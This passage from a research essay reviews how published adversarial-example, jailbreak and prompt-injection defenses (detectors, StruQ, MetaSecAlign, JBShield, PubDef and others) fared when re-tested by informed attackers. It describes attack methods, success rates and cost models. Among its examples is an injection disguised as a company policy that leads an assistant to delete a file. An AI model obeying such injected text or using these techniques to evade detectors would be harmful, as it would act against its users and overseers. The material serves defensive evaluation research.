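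Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as "a negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A claim that at most 5% of attacks succeed is also negative, since it means that no method of attack succeeds more than 5% of the time. A single method that reaches 60% is enough to refute the claim, but failed attempts can't prove it, however many there are. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at most fail to show that the defense is broken.

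How much a failure shows depends on how good the attempt was. Suppose that before the test a defense has probability $p$ of being breakable, and that the attack would break a breakable defense with probability $q$. If the attack fails, the probability that the defense is breakable becomes

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

If a defense has an even chance of being breakable ($p = 0.5$), the failure of a stock attack that would break a breakable defense 10% of the time ($q = 0.1$) lowers that chance only to 47%. The failure of a careful adaptive attack with $q = 0.9$ lowers it to 9%. But an even chance is optimistic for a new defense, since Carlini and colleagues report that most proposals soon turned out to be wrong. With $p = 0.9$, the defense still has a 47% chance of being breakable after the careful attack fails, and an 89% chance after the stock attack fails.

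The person running the test also influences $q$. Someone who has spent months on a defense can easily take a failed attack as good news and stop looking, even though the attack may have failed because of a setup mistake that goes unnoticed unless someone searches for it. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defenders to change their mindset completely once the defense is finished and try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work.

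The fourth premise has two exceptions. One is a mathematical proof, which can limit what any attack achieves, including attacks nobody has thought of. The tester's skill then no longer matters. According to Carlini and colleagues, proofs in 2019 usually required a network designed for the purpose and guaranteed much less robustness than the best unproven defenses seemed to offer. They also covered only particular inputs, so a proof for 1,000 test images guaranteed nothing about other images.

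The other exception is a claim about current attacks only. If a developer says only that a filter stops most of the injections now in circulation, a sample of those injections is a fair way to test the claim. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, even though they got past every detector they tried. But the results of such a test don't support a claim about all attacks.

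### Worst cases without an attacker

When the aim is only to measure worst-case behavior, such as how a car's camera performs under an unusual combination of light and dirt, the argument doesn't need the premise about secrecy. There is nobody to hide the method from.

The developer still fixes the model before knowing which weather conditions it will meet, even though weather doesn't adapt to the model as an attacker would. The worst case is still the maximum over everything that could happen to that particular model. A fixed set of difficult images chosen to fool an older model is again a poor estimate of it, because the images that fool one model may not be the worst for another.

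Even when there is no attacker, a tester looking for the worst case should know the whole defense. Withholding information can only make the search worse, and without an attacker no threat model justifies withholding it. This applies even to a legitimate secret key. A secret pixel order might keep an attacker from finding an image that makes the model fail, but it doesn't prevent such an image from occurring by chance, so the tester should have the key.

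The premise about refutation still holds, because the claim "this system never fails within these limits" covers every input, whoever or whatever produces it.

Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, that is strong evidence that random events won't either. A successful attack doesn't show that random events will cause a failure, because a tester with full knowledge may find one that would occur by chance once in a trillion trips. Such a rare failure is still dangerous if there is a real attacker who can produce it on purpose. Otherwise, its importance depends on how often the conditions for it arise, which the attack doesn't measure.

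## What happened when defenses were re-tested by informed attackers

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly designed attacks for published defenses and compared the results with the original claims. Most of the defenses did far worse the second time. This supports full-knowledge testing, but the second team usually also had a stronger attack and put in more effort, so the difference may not be due only to its knowledge of the defense.

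### Ten detectors in 2017

The re-tests from 2017 to 2022 covered small image and graph classifiers, and their figures can't be used to judge current defenses. The earliest is still worth studying closely because it ran the same basic attack with and without knowledge of the defense.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* covers ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed detecting adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner tested them on handwritten digits, small color photographs or both. They used their own smallest-change attack, described earlier, and aimed each time for a particular wrong label. They recorded how often the attack got through and how much it changed the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average change was 2.05 against an undefended digit classifier. A detector that failed to stop the attack could still be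 useful if it forced the attacker to make changes that people would notice.

The table shows the detectors for which the paper gives results for both kinds of attacker.

| Detector | Images | Oblivious attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker | Average change needed, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class added to the classifier | Digits | Detector catches 98.5% | Attack succeeds 100% of the time | 2.05, 2.26 |
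| Separate network that examines the image | Digits | Detector catches 98% | Attack succeeds 100% of the time | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | Photographs | Detector catches 81%, with false alarms on 28% of ordinary images | Attack evades the detector completely | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Check for unstable answers when parts of the network are switched off at random | Digits | Detector catches 75% | Attack succeeds 98% of the time | 2.05, 3.68 |
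| Blurring the image first | Digits | 80% of the attacks stop working | Attack works as before | No increase |

The first two detectors would look excellent in a test against an oblivious attacker. An attacker who knew about them succeeded every time and had to change the image only about 10% more.

To attack the second detector, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function $G$ with one extra class. Each ordinary class keeps the score that the classifier gives it. If $S(x)$ is the highest of those scores and $D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm, the extra class gets the score

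$$G_{\text{extra}}(x) = \big(1 + D(x)\big)\,S(x)$$

When the detector flags an input, the factor $1 + D(x)$ is greater than 1, so $G$ chooses the extra class (as long as the highest ordinary score is positive). When the detector doesn't flag the input, $G$ chooses an ordinary class. An attacker who makes $G$ choose a particular ordinary class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and can do so with an attack designed for undefended classifiers.

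This method mostly failed against the detector that switches off parts of the network at random, which caught 60% of the images even though Carlini and Wagner knew everything about the defense. They found that the value of their objective varied too much for the search to work well, so they wrote a new one. With it, they searched for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the network all mislabel in the same way, and they succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack had to change photographs about five times as much as before, but people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

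One of the detectors had seemed to work because of a quirk in the digit dataset. It looked for unusual patterns in the directions along which ordinary images vary least. In that dataset, the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero, and the detector picked up the slight changes that attacks tended to make to them. It found no difference between attacked and ordinary photographs, and an informed attacker could get past it on digits by not changing images along those directions.

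Carlini and Wagner found six of the ten detectors much less effective than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. For example, the first stage of one detector had a reported detection rate of 80% with no false alarms. Against a stronger attack, it caught 62% of altered digits and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary ones. In such cases, the original tests had missed the weakness because their attacks were too weak.

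Keeping the trained detector secret helped little. For the design with an extra class, the attacker trained a copy on separate data and used it to build the images. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as against an unprotected classifier under the same conditions, and the average change to the images rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

### Later image and graph defenses

The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed, without mathematical proof, that these defenses withstood white-box attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models set in the original papers. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training.

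By 2020, many designers had accepted that they should try adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defenses from major conferences whose designers had done so, and got past all of them. The designers knew their own defenses, so a lack of information can't explain why their tests missed these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and that a tester has to tune the attack carefully to each defense.

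The same problem turned up in graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, such as papers that cite one another. An attacker can add or remove links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses for *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) and found that designers had tested nearly all of them only with attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. When they designed adaptive attacks against seven popular defenses, most offered little or no improvement over an undefended network.

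### Twelve language-model defenses in 2025

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers who moved on to language models forgot these lessons. They re-tested twelve defenses, using the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defense. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each example, and in each round it tried an input and saw the response and a score.

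In the search attack, one language model proposed new wordings based on earlier attempts, and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search kept the most promising wordings and built on them, using at most 800 queries. When the defense was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

The defenses fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting (marking the trusted text) and Prompt Sandwiching (repeating the user's request) are the two prompting defenses mentioned earlier. RPO uses automated search to find a prompt that stops jailbreaks.
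- **Training.** Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert harmful internal states before they affect the output. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to resist prompt injection.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor check text for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** DataSentinel and MELON, which the attackers got past as described earlier, rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to anticipate.

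The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but in the re-tests the rates were above 90% for most defenses. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had an originally reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the search attack reached 96%. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient-based attack 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried against StruQ.

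The attacks on StruQ and similar defenses often worked by imitating the developer's instructions. One attack that got past the Protect AI filter was disguised as a company policy requiring staff to log calendar changes by deleting a tracking file. It did not openly tell the assistant to ignore the user, so a filter would have trouble catching it without also blocking many legitimate messages.

An automated attacker can also exploit the scoring. During the work on StruQ, the attacking model learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target more likely to echo it, which raised the score without revealing much about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked by hand whether the attacks had exploited the scoring.

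Eight of the defenses can be compared on AgentDojo, where Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack and their search attack on 80 scenarios. The first eight rows of the table use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The last two compare Llama-3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign, a further-trained version of that model.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
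|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini) | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| None (Llama) | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

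Several of these defenses barely reduced the success of the fixed attack. With PromptGuard in place, the attack's success rate fell only from 30% to 26%, so the filter's weakness here was clear even without an adaptive attack. PIGuard held up best, but an agent using it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

The defenses did better with GPT-5 Mini. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, but 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures and warn that results vary a lot between runs. They ran one search per scenario, so part of the difference may be luck. But the Spotlighting result is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness.

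### JBShield and its replacement in 2026

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a language model's internal calculations. It computes two scores, one for how "toxic" the request appears to the model and one for how much it resembles a known kind of jailbreak, and flags the request only if both exceed their thresholds. The original paper reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even against attacks modified to target the two scores. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the paper doesn't describe the modified attack in detail and that no code for it was public.

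They tested JBShield with an attacker who had the weights of Llama-3-8B and knew everything about the defense. The attack adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps replacing individual tokens to improve an objective, for up to 600 steps per request. They compared three objectives on 100 requests:

1. Weaken the model's tendency to refuse, ignoring the detector.
2. Lower the detector's scores, ignoring refusal.
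3. Weaken refusal and lower the toxic score together.

The third objective exploits the detector's rule of raising an alarm only when both scores are high. In the best configuration, every string the attack produced had a high jailbreak score but a toxic score below its threshold, so the detector raised no alarm.

Derya and Sunar report success rates of 6.1%, 50.0% and 53.4% for the best version of each objective, counting only the requests for which the attack produced a string (98, 94 and 88 out of 100). Out of all 100 requests, the rates are about 6%, 47% and 47%. The combined objective therefore jailbroke no more requests than the objective that only lowered the toxic score, and the large improvement came from targeting the detector.

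JBShield also has a second stage that adjusts the model's internal state when it detects a problem. With that stage included, the combined attack succeeded on 30.7% of the requests for which it produced a string. Derya and Sunar recalibrated the detector with different numbers of example prompts and reran the attack each time. The success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so recalibrating didn't restore the protection the way a new cryptographic key would.

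They then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's tendency to refuse at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives a profile of 15 numbers. RTV flags any prompt whose profile is far from those of both ordinary harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, it caught all 164 strings built to attack JBShield.

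RTV's designers also attacked it with full knowledge. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. They explain that the attacker's two goals conflict because weakening refusal makes a prompt's profile look less like that of a harmless request. The successes came after 181 steps on average, which suggests that running the attack for longer wouldn't help much.

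The 7% is still weak evidence that RTV is robust. It comes from attacks by RTV's own designers on a single model, the same kind of evidence that had made JBShield look secure. RTV also did worse than JBShield against some published attacks. It caught 58% of jailbreaks written by PAIR, an automated method that produces fluent prompts, whereas JBShield caught 77%. An attacker who knew about RTV could start from the fluent prompts it misses instead of from random-looking tokens. RTV's designers acknowledge the weakness but didn't test such an attack.

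### Knowledge or effort?

To measure how much knowing the defense helps an attacker, a tester has to keep the attack and the effort the same and change only what the attacker knows. Most re-tests instead compared an old, weak, uninformed attack with a new, strong, informed one.

In the AgentDojo experiments, replacing the fixed attack with the search raised the success rate against Llama-3.3 70B, which had no defense, from 35% to 100%. The same change raised the rate against MetaSecAlign from 5% to 96%. Most of MetaSecAlign's increase probably came from a better attack that could keep trying, because the search also caused a large increase when there was no defense to adapt to.

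For a company choosing a defense, it is more useful to compare the search attack's results with and without that defense. MetaSecAlign lowered the search attack's success rate by four percentage points and slowed the attack, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37. Someone who had seen only the fixed attack, whose success rate fell from 35% to 5%, would have expected a much larger benefit.

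Two attacks on JBShield had the same access to the model and the same step limit, but the one that ignored its detector succeeded on 6 of 100 requests and the one that targeted it succeeded on 47. Extra computing power doesn't explain the difference, since the attack that targeted the detector needed only about 40 steps on average. However, the informed attacker could also check each attempt against the detector and stop once one got through, so the test measures the combined effect of knowing the design and having a copy to practice on.

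For MELON, the effect was smaller, with the search attack's success rate rising from 76% to 95%, as described earlier.

The difference may depend on how a defense works. JBShield and the 2017 detectors check for a particular signal, and an attack that isn't designed to avoid it will often trigger it. An attacker who knows about the signal can avoid it. Prompting defenses try to make the model pay more attention to the user and don't check for a specific signal, so an attacker mainly needs text that the model will follow, and can find it by trial and error.

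An attacker who knows how a defense works can still fail to break it by using that knowledge badly. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the randomized detector did poorly, and the designers of the thirteen defenses in Tramèr and colleagues' study had missed attacks on their own defenses. Whether a defense survives an informed attack therefore depends on the attacker's effort and skill.

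### Which defenses get re-tested

Someone who wants to show that defenses fail can choose ones that look easy to break, and researchers may be less likely to publish attacks that didn't work. Published results could therefore make defenses look worse than they are, depending on how each study chose its targets.

| Study | How it chose the defenses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | All ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection | None withstood an informed attacker; one was not completely broken |
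| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Defenses at one conference that claimed white-box security without proof | Six broken, one partly broken, two held up |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen chosen to teach the method | All broken |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2022 | Seven popular defenses out of 49 surveyed | Most offered little or no improvement |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Twelve chosen to cover a wide range of techniques | Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time |

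The first two studies are the best evidence about defenses in general, because they tested whole groups of defenses instead of picking individual ones. Most of the defenses in both groups failed. The thirteen defenses in the 2020 study show that designers can miss attacks on their own defenses, but they were chosen for teaching, so they can't show how often this happens.

The graph study directly attacked only seven of the 49 defenses it surveyed. There isn't much reason to expect the other 42 to be better, since the seven were popular and covered the main approaches, and almost none of the 49 had faced an adaptive attack. Still, even if all seven had failed completely, the others could in principle be better.

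Nasr and colleagues deliberately excluded "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction can't add a new tool call to the plan. They left these systems out because their attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They also note that these systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Because of this exclusion, their study can't support the claim that every kind of defense fails against an informed attacker.

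Adversarial training is the best-known image defense that held up when re-tested. The re-test by Uesato and colleagues, described earlier, barely changed its accuracy, which was 47%. Its designers' claim had been accurate, but the defense was far from secure, since the model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

Nasr and colleagues think details of the training explain why some defenses hold up. Training on a fixed collection of attacks generated in advance, the method used for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, usually fails against new attacks. Adversarial training does better when it searches for the worst attack at every step, but only against the kinds of attack included in that search. This plausibly explains why those three defenses failed, but it doesn't show that training with such a search would work on language models, where finding the worst attack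 is much harder.

A more recent defense, described in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), also appears to have survived. The system ranks each input by its source. Ordinary code outside the model uses only trusted inputs to decide which task to perform and which actions to allow. Before the model answers, the system also rewrites less trusted text as plain statements of fact, with any commands removed.

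Shkolnikov tested the system with an attacking model, Gemma 4 31B, in several roles. One attacker knew the defense and built a replica of the rewriting step, while another saw only the system's answers. The defense stopped 87% of the attacks in both cases, compared with 94% in an earlier test with fixed attacks. The design guarantees that attacks can't trigger an unauthorized action, and none of the 12 attempts to do so worked. The attacks that succeeded changed only the text of the answer, for example by turning a summary into a haiku.

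The defense did equally well against informed and uninformed attackers, as a designer following Kerckhoffs's principle would hope, but the test was too small to establish that the true rates are equal. Each attacker faced 30 scenarios, and the defense succeeded in 26 against each (87%, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 70% to 95%). The test could easily have missed a true gap of ten points between the two attackers. Shkolnikov also gave the uninformed attacker another model's judgment of whether each attempt had worked, which a real outsider would have to work out alone.

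The attackers also had a budget of only 10, apparently ten attempts per scenario. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, half of the successful searches against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 13 queries or more. The attackers and tasks differed, but a limit of ten would have stopped many of those searches before they succeeded. Shkolnikov's informed attacker may therefore have done no better than the uninformed one because neither had enough attempts to find the attacks a longer search would find.

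## The objection that full knowledge is needlessly pessimistic

Most of the attackers in the re-tests were researchers with a copy of the defense and plenty of time and computing power. People who protect real systems often object that their opponents are nothing like this. They argue that preparing for an attacker with full knowledge adds protection developers don't need and usually makes the model less accurate.

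Kerckhoffs's principle assumes only that the attacker knows the design of the defense. Many tests also give the attacker the model's weights and unlimited attempts. The evidence for the objection mostly concerns these additions, so it can be strong without counting much against the principle.

### What attackers do in practice

The best-known statement of the objection is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and security staff at companies including Meta and Norton. They searched for adversarial inputs in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that classifies screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these by eye until they found 100 that might have been adversarial.

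The phishers' tricks were simple. In 25 of the 100 pages they changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they blurred its logo, in 20 they cropped it or other content, and in 16 they left the name out. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires access to a model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers who succeed with easy methods have little reason to use harder ones. They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

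*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect network intrusions. An outsider can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper therefore concludes that the practical attack is to alter the traffic blindly, and that defenses against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. The prompt injections that security companies have found in emails and web pages are simple too.

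This evidence shows that simple attacks are common, but sophisticated attacks could also be common and go undetected. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial inputs among the pages the detector was uncertain about. But a good adversarial input would make the detector confidently classify a phishing page as harmless, and the page would never reach an analyst. The reviewers also chose their 100 pages by eye, although an attacker can fool an image classifier with changes that nobody can see. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the phishers made even these 100 pages without asking them. A database of failures has a similar bias, because it contains only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

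An attacker also doesn't need gradients to adapt to a defense. For example, a phisher who blurs a logo has guessed that some program reads logos. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the argument that real attackers don't compute gradients, and assumes that they would instead run a similar search using random changes, keeping whichever worked best. That is only an assumption, but the gradient-free attack by Uesato and colleagues did defeat a defense that had looked strong.

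With language models, attackers' use of plain text is even less reassuring, because plain text is often the best attack available, as Nasr and colleagues' red-teaming competition showed. An attacker who hides one crude sentence in a resume may be unskilled, but a skilled attacker would use the same method with better sentences.

Another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases shows how little inside knowledge a capable attacker may need. Contestants in a 2021 competition received ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code, without changing how it looked, until seven detectors each gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could submit as many pages as they liked but saw only the probabilities.

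| Final rank | Queries used | When the team finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (two scientists from Kaspersky) | 320 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 |

All four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the winners used fewer than five queries per page and detector. Apruzzese and colleagues use this to argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack, since the winners apparently put in much more human work than the person who finished third. The result also weakens the argument that attackers with limited knowledge are a minor threat, because the contestants had neither the detectors' code nor their weights. Real phishers would have a harder time, because they rarely see exact probabilities from seven detectors for every page they try.

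### What outsiders can reach

Deployed systems are often much harder to query than the models in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four stages:

1. Is a program, and not a person, performing the action?
2. Did the account get its access legitimately?
3. Does the account behave like a spammer's?
4. Does the post itself break the rules, for example by containing nudity?

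The classifiers that researchers usually attack are mostly in the last stage. The first stage blocks the rapid automated queries that many black-box attacks require. A spammer whose post disappears can't easily tell which stage stopped it, and the same post may get a different response another time.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry to find out how common such restrictions are. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both get the model itself and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack on a deployed system requires. Another 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs but not get the model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume that attackers have more access than they usually do.

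The survey also compared the number of queries outsiders could send with the number black-box attacks need. Of 11 published attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. That figure understates how practical the attacks are, because systems that accept more queries are also vulnerable to them. In the higher categories combined, about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, including 15.6% who set no limit. That would be enough for ten of the 11 attacks. But 36.5% allowed no queries and 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, so restricting queries does protect many systems.

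The 4.1% figure is a low estimate of how often attackers could have the weights, because it counts only access open to third parties and leaves out employees, clients and thieves. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be larger. In addition, 48.1% of respondents said they start from another organization's model and train it further. If the starting model is public, an outsider can use it to build transfer attacks, since it is closely related to the target.

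The survey also didn't ask whether outsiders know how a system's defenses work. A company can keep its weights on a locked server while its engineers describe its spam filter at a conference. Most of what Grosse and colleagues found is therefore evidence against assuming white-box access, but it is little help in judging whether an attacker will learn the method.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the field has been too lenient with attacks and too strict with defenses. A typical test gives the attacker direct, unlimited access to the model, as if nothing else protected it. A defense then has to be nearly perfect on its own, and reviewers may reject it just because they suspect some future attack will work. They point out that all 31 defenses against adversarial inputs in a widely used IBM toolbox either change the model or filter its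 inputs, and that none uses the rest of the system.

Eykholt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a published attack on a program that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to open a particular patient's file and looks up other patients' files to disguise it. This person is assumed to have the detector's weights and all or part of the hospital's access logs. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the weights without arousing suspicion. They estimate that even the version with partial logs requires knowledge of roughly 24,700 lookups from one week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in that time. Someone in the IT department might have all this information, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

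This argument is convincing against giving the nurse the weights, but weak against telling the nurse how the detector works. Hospital staff can learn what triggers an alarm from training sessions, from colleagues who have been questioned, or by triggering one themselves. An insider who leaves can tell other people. Knowing the design is a much smaller privilege than having the model, and Kerckhoffs's principle requires a tester to grant only that knowledge.

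Eykholt and colleagues also object that defenders aren't allowed to exploit an obvious weakness of current attacks. To learn about a model, attackers usually send it many strange queries, which simple monitoring can detect before the real attack begins. But full-knowledge testing lets a defender include monitoring in the threat model, as long as the tester's attacker knows about it. Showing that monitoring stops existing attacks is a static evaluation, because their designers had no reason to keep the queries inconspicuous. An attacker who expects monitoring could spread queries over many accounts, or send most of them to a substitute model.

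### PubDef and the cost in accuracy

Protecting a model against white-box attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, an undefended network is right 80.4% of the time, while the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture is right 63.0% of the time. A company that deployed the adversarially trained one would get about 17 more wrong answers on every 100 ordinary photographs, even if nobody ever attacked the network.

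Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, try to avoid most of that loss by defending against a weaker attacker. They start from ordinary security measures, such as keeping the weights secret, returning only a label, and monitoring queries. The model then needs to withstand only what these measures can't stop, which they take to be transfer attacks from public models. Their attacker can:

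- download any public model trained for the same task
- run a known attack algorithm on it
- submit the resulting images to the target

The attacker doesn't have the target's weights or training data, can't train or fine-tune a network, and can't make many queries.

This leaves the attacker with a finite list of choices, which Sitawarin and colleagues analyze as a game. With $s$ public models and $a$ algorithms, the attacker has $sa$ possible attacks. In a simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate model against each attack and randomly chooses one for each image. In their test with four public models and one algorithm, each of the defender's models did well against the attack it had trained on and often worse against the others. When both sides chose their probabilities as well as possible, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%.

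The defender can do better by training one model against all the attacks at once. If $x'_i$ is the altered version of image $x$ produced by attack $i$, the defender looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{sa}\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x'_i),y\big)\right]$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The second is its average loss on attacked images, where $\pi_i$ is the weight given to attack $i$. With equal weights on the four attacks, the model's accuracy against them was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. An attacker who picked the best of the four could lower its accuracy only to 90.4%, compared with 73.0% in the simple game. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best solution to this larger game, so Sitawarin and colleagues rely on practical shortcuts.

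One shortcut is to train against only a few public models. PubDef, a defense built this way, groups public models by how they were trained, for example normally or to resist blurring and other kinds of image damage, and uses one from each group. For ImageNet that meant three models. PubDef was then tested against 264 attacks, made by running 11 algorithms on each of 24 public models, and its reported accuracy is the figure under the most successful attack.

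| ImageNet model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the best of the transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef does much better than adversarial training on both measures, which is the strongest evidence that a realistic threat model can be worthwhile. It also holds up fairly well against attacks it wasn't trained on, with an accuracy of 70.6% against the attacks used in training and 63.0% against the most effective of all 264 attacks.

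PubDef does badly against other attackers. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero. In a test on small color photographs, an attack that used 1,000 queries cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, while an adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to the input, an existing defense against such attacks, raised PubDef's accuracy to 79.8% and the adversarially trained model's to 78.9%. The noise also reduced PubDef's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 96.1% to 88.9%, so the other security measures have drawbacks too.

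#### Does PubDef break Kerckhoffs's principle?

PubDef assumes a weaker attacker than the white-box one, but it still follows Kerckhoffs's principle in form, with its weights as the key. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and picks whichever public model and algorithm work best against it. They also published their method and code, and the only secrets are the weights and the training data.

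PubDef's weights, like those of other models, are a poor key by the two tests for a secret. Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef is suitable only where the weights can stay secret, because attackers can reverse-engineer a model that ships to users.

Much of PubDef's protection comes from the assumption that the attacker can't train a network, which limits what attackers can do rather than what they know. Someone who followed the published training procedure on similar data would have a private PubDef model, and attacks built on it would probably transfer better than attacks built on the public models. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a dedicated, well-funded attacker could train a substitute, perhaps using the target's own answers as labels, and might get past the defense. Ge and colleagues' translucent-box attacker, who knows the whole training process but not the weights, is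 therefore outside PubDef's threat model.

The 264 attacks are also a fixed list of published methods. The attacker can choose among them but can't design a new one for PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried attacks built on several public models at once, and these did no better than the best single-model attack. The 63% is therefore a fair measure of how well PubDef resists someone who downloads a public model and runs standard software. It doesn't measure how well PubDef resists someone who reads the paper and uses a few graphics processors to design a new attack.

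Kerckhoffs's principle lets a defender assume limits on the attacker's capabilities, as long as the threat model states them. Kloft and Laskov, for example, limited the share of traffic their attacker controlled, which a defender can measure. But a defender can't easily check whether an attacker can train a network, and training one gets cheaper over time.

### When other controls are enough

Some critics think most companies don't need a robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue this with a simple cost model in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*.

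Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the fraction of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$, and a mistake caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs no more often on attacked inputs than on others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models cost the same when

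$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=\big(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this simplifies to $z = pA$. For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, which few robust models reach.

The assumption about the robust model is generous to it, but the assumption of equal costs works heavily against it. Both can be replaced with something more realistic. Let $r$ be the defended model's accuracy under attack. The defense prevents a fraction $r$ of the successful attacks and adds $z$ errors per ordinary input, so it pays for itself when

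$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{z}{r}\cdot\frac{c_n}{c_a}$$

The table applies this to the ImageNet figures above. It gives the share of inputs that would have to be attacks before each defense was worth its loss of accuracy.

| Cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary mistake | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|
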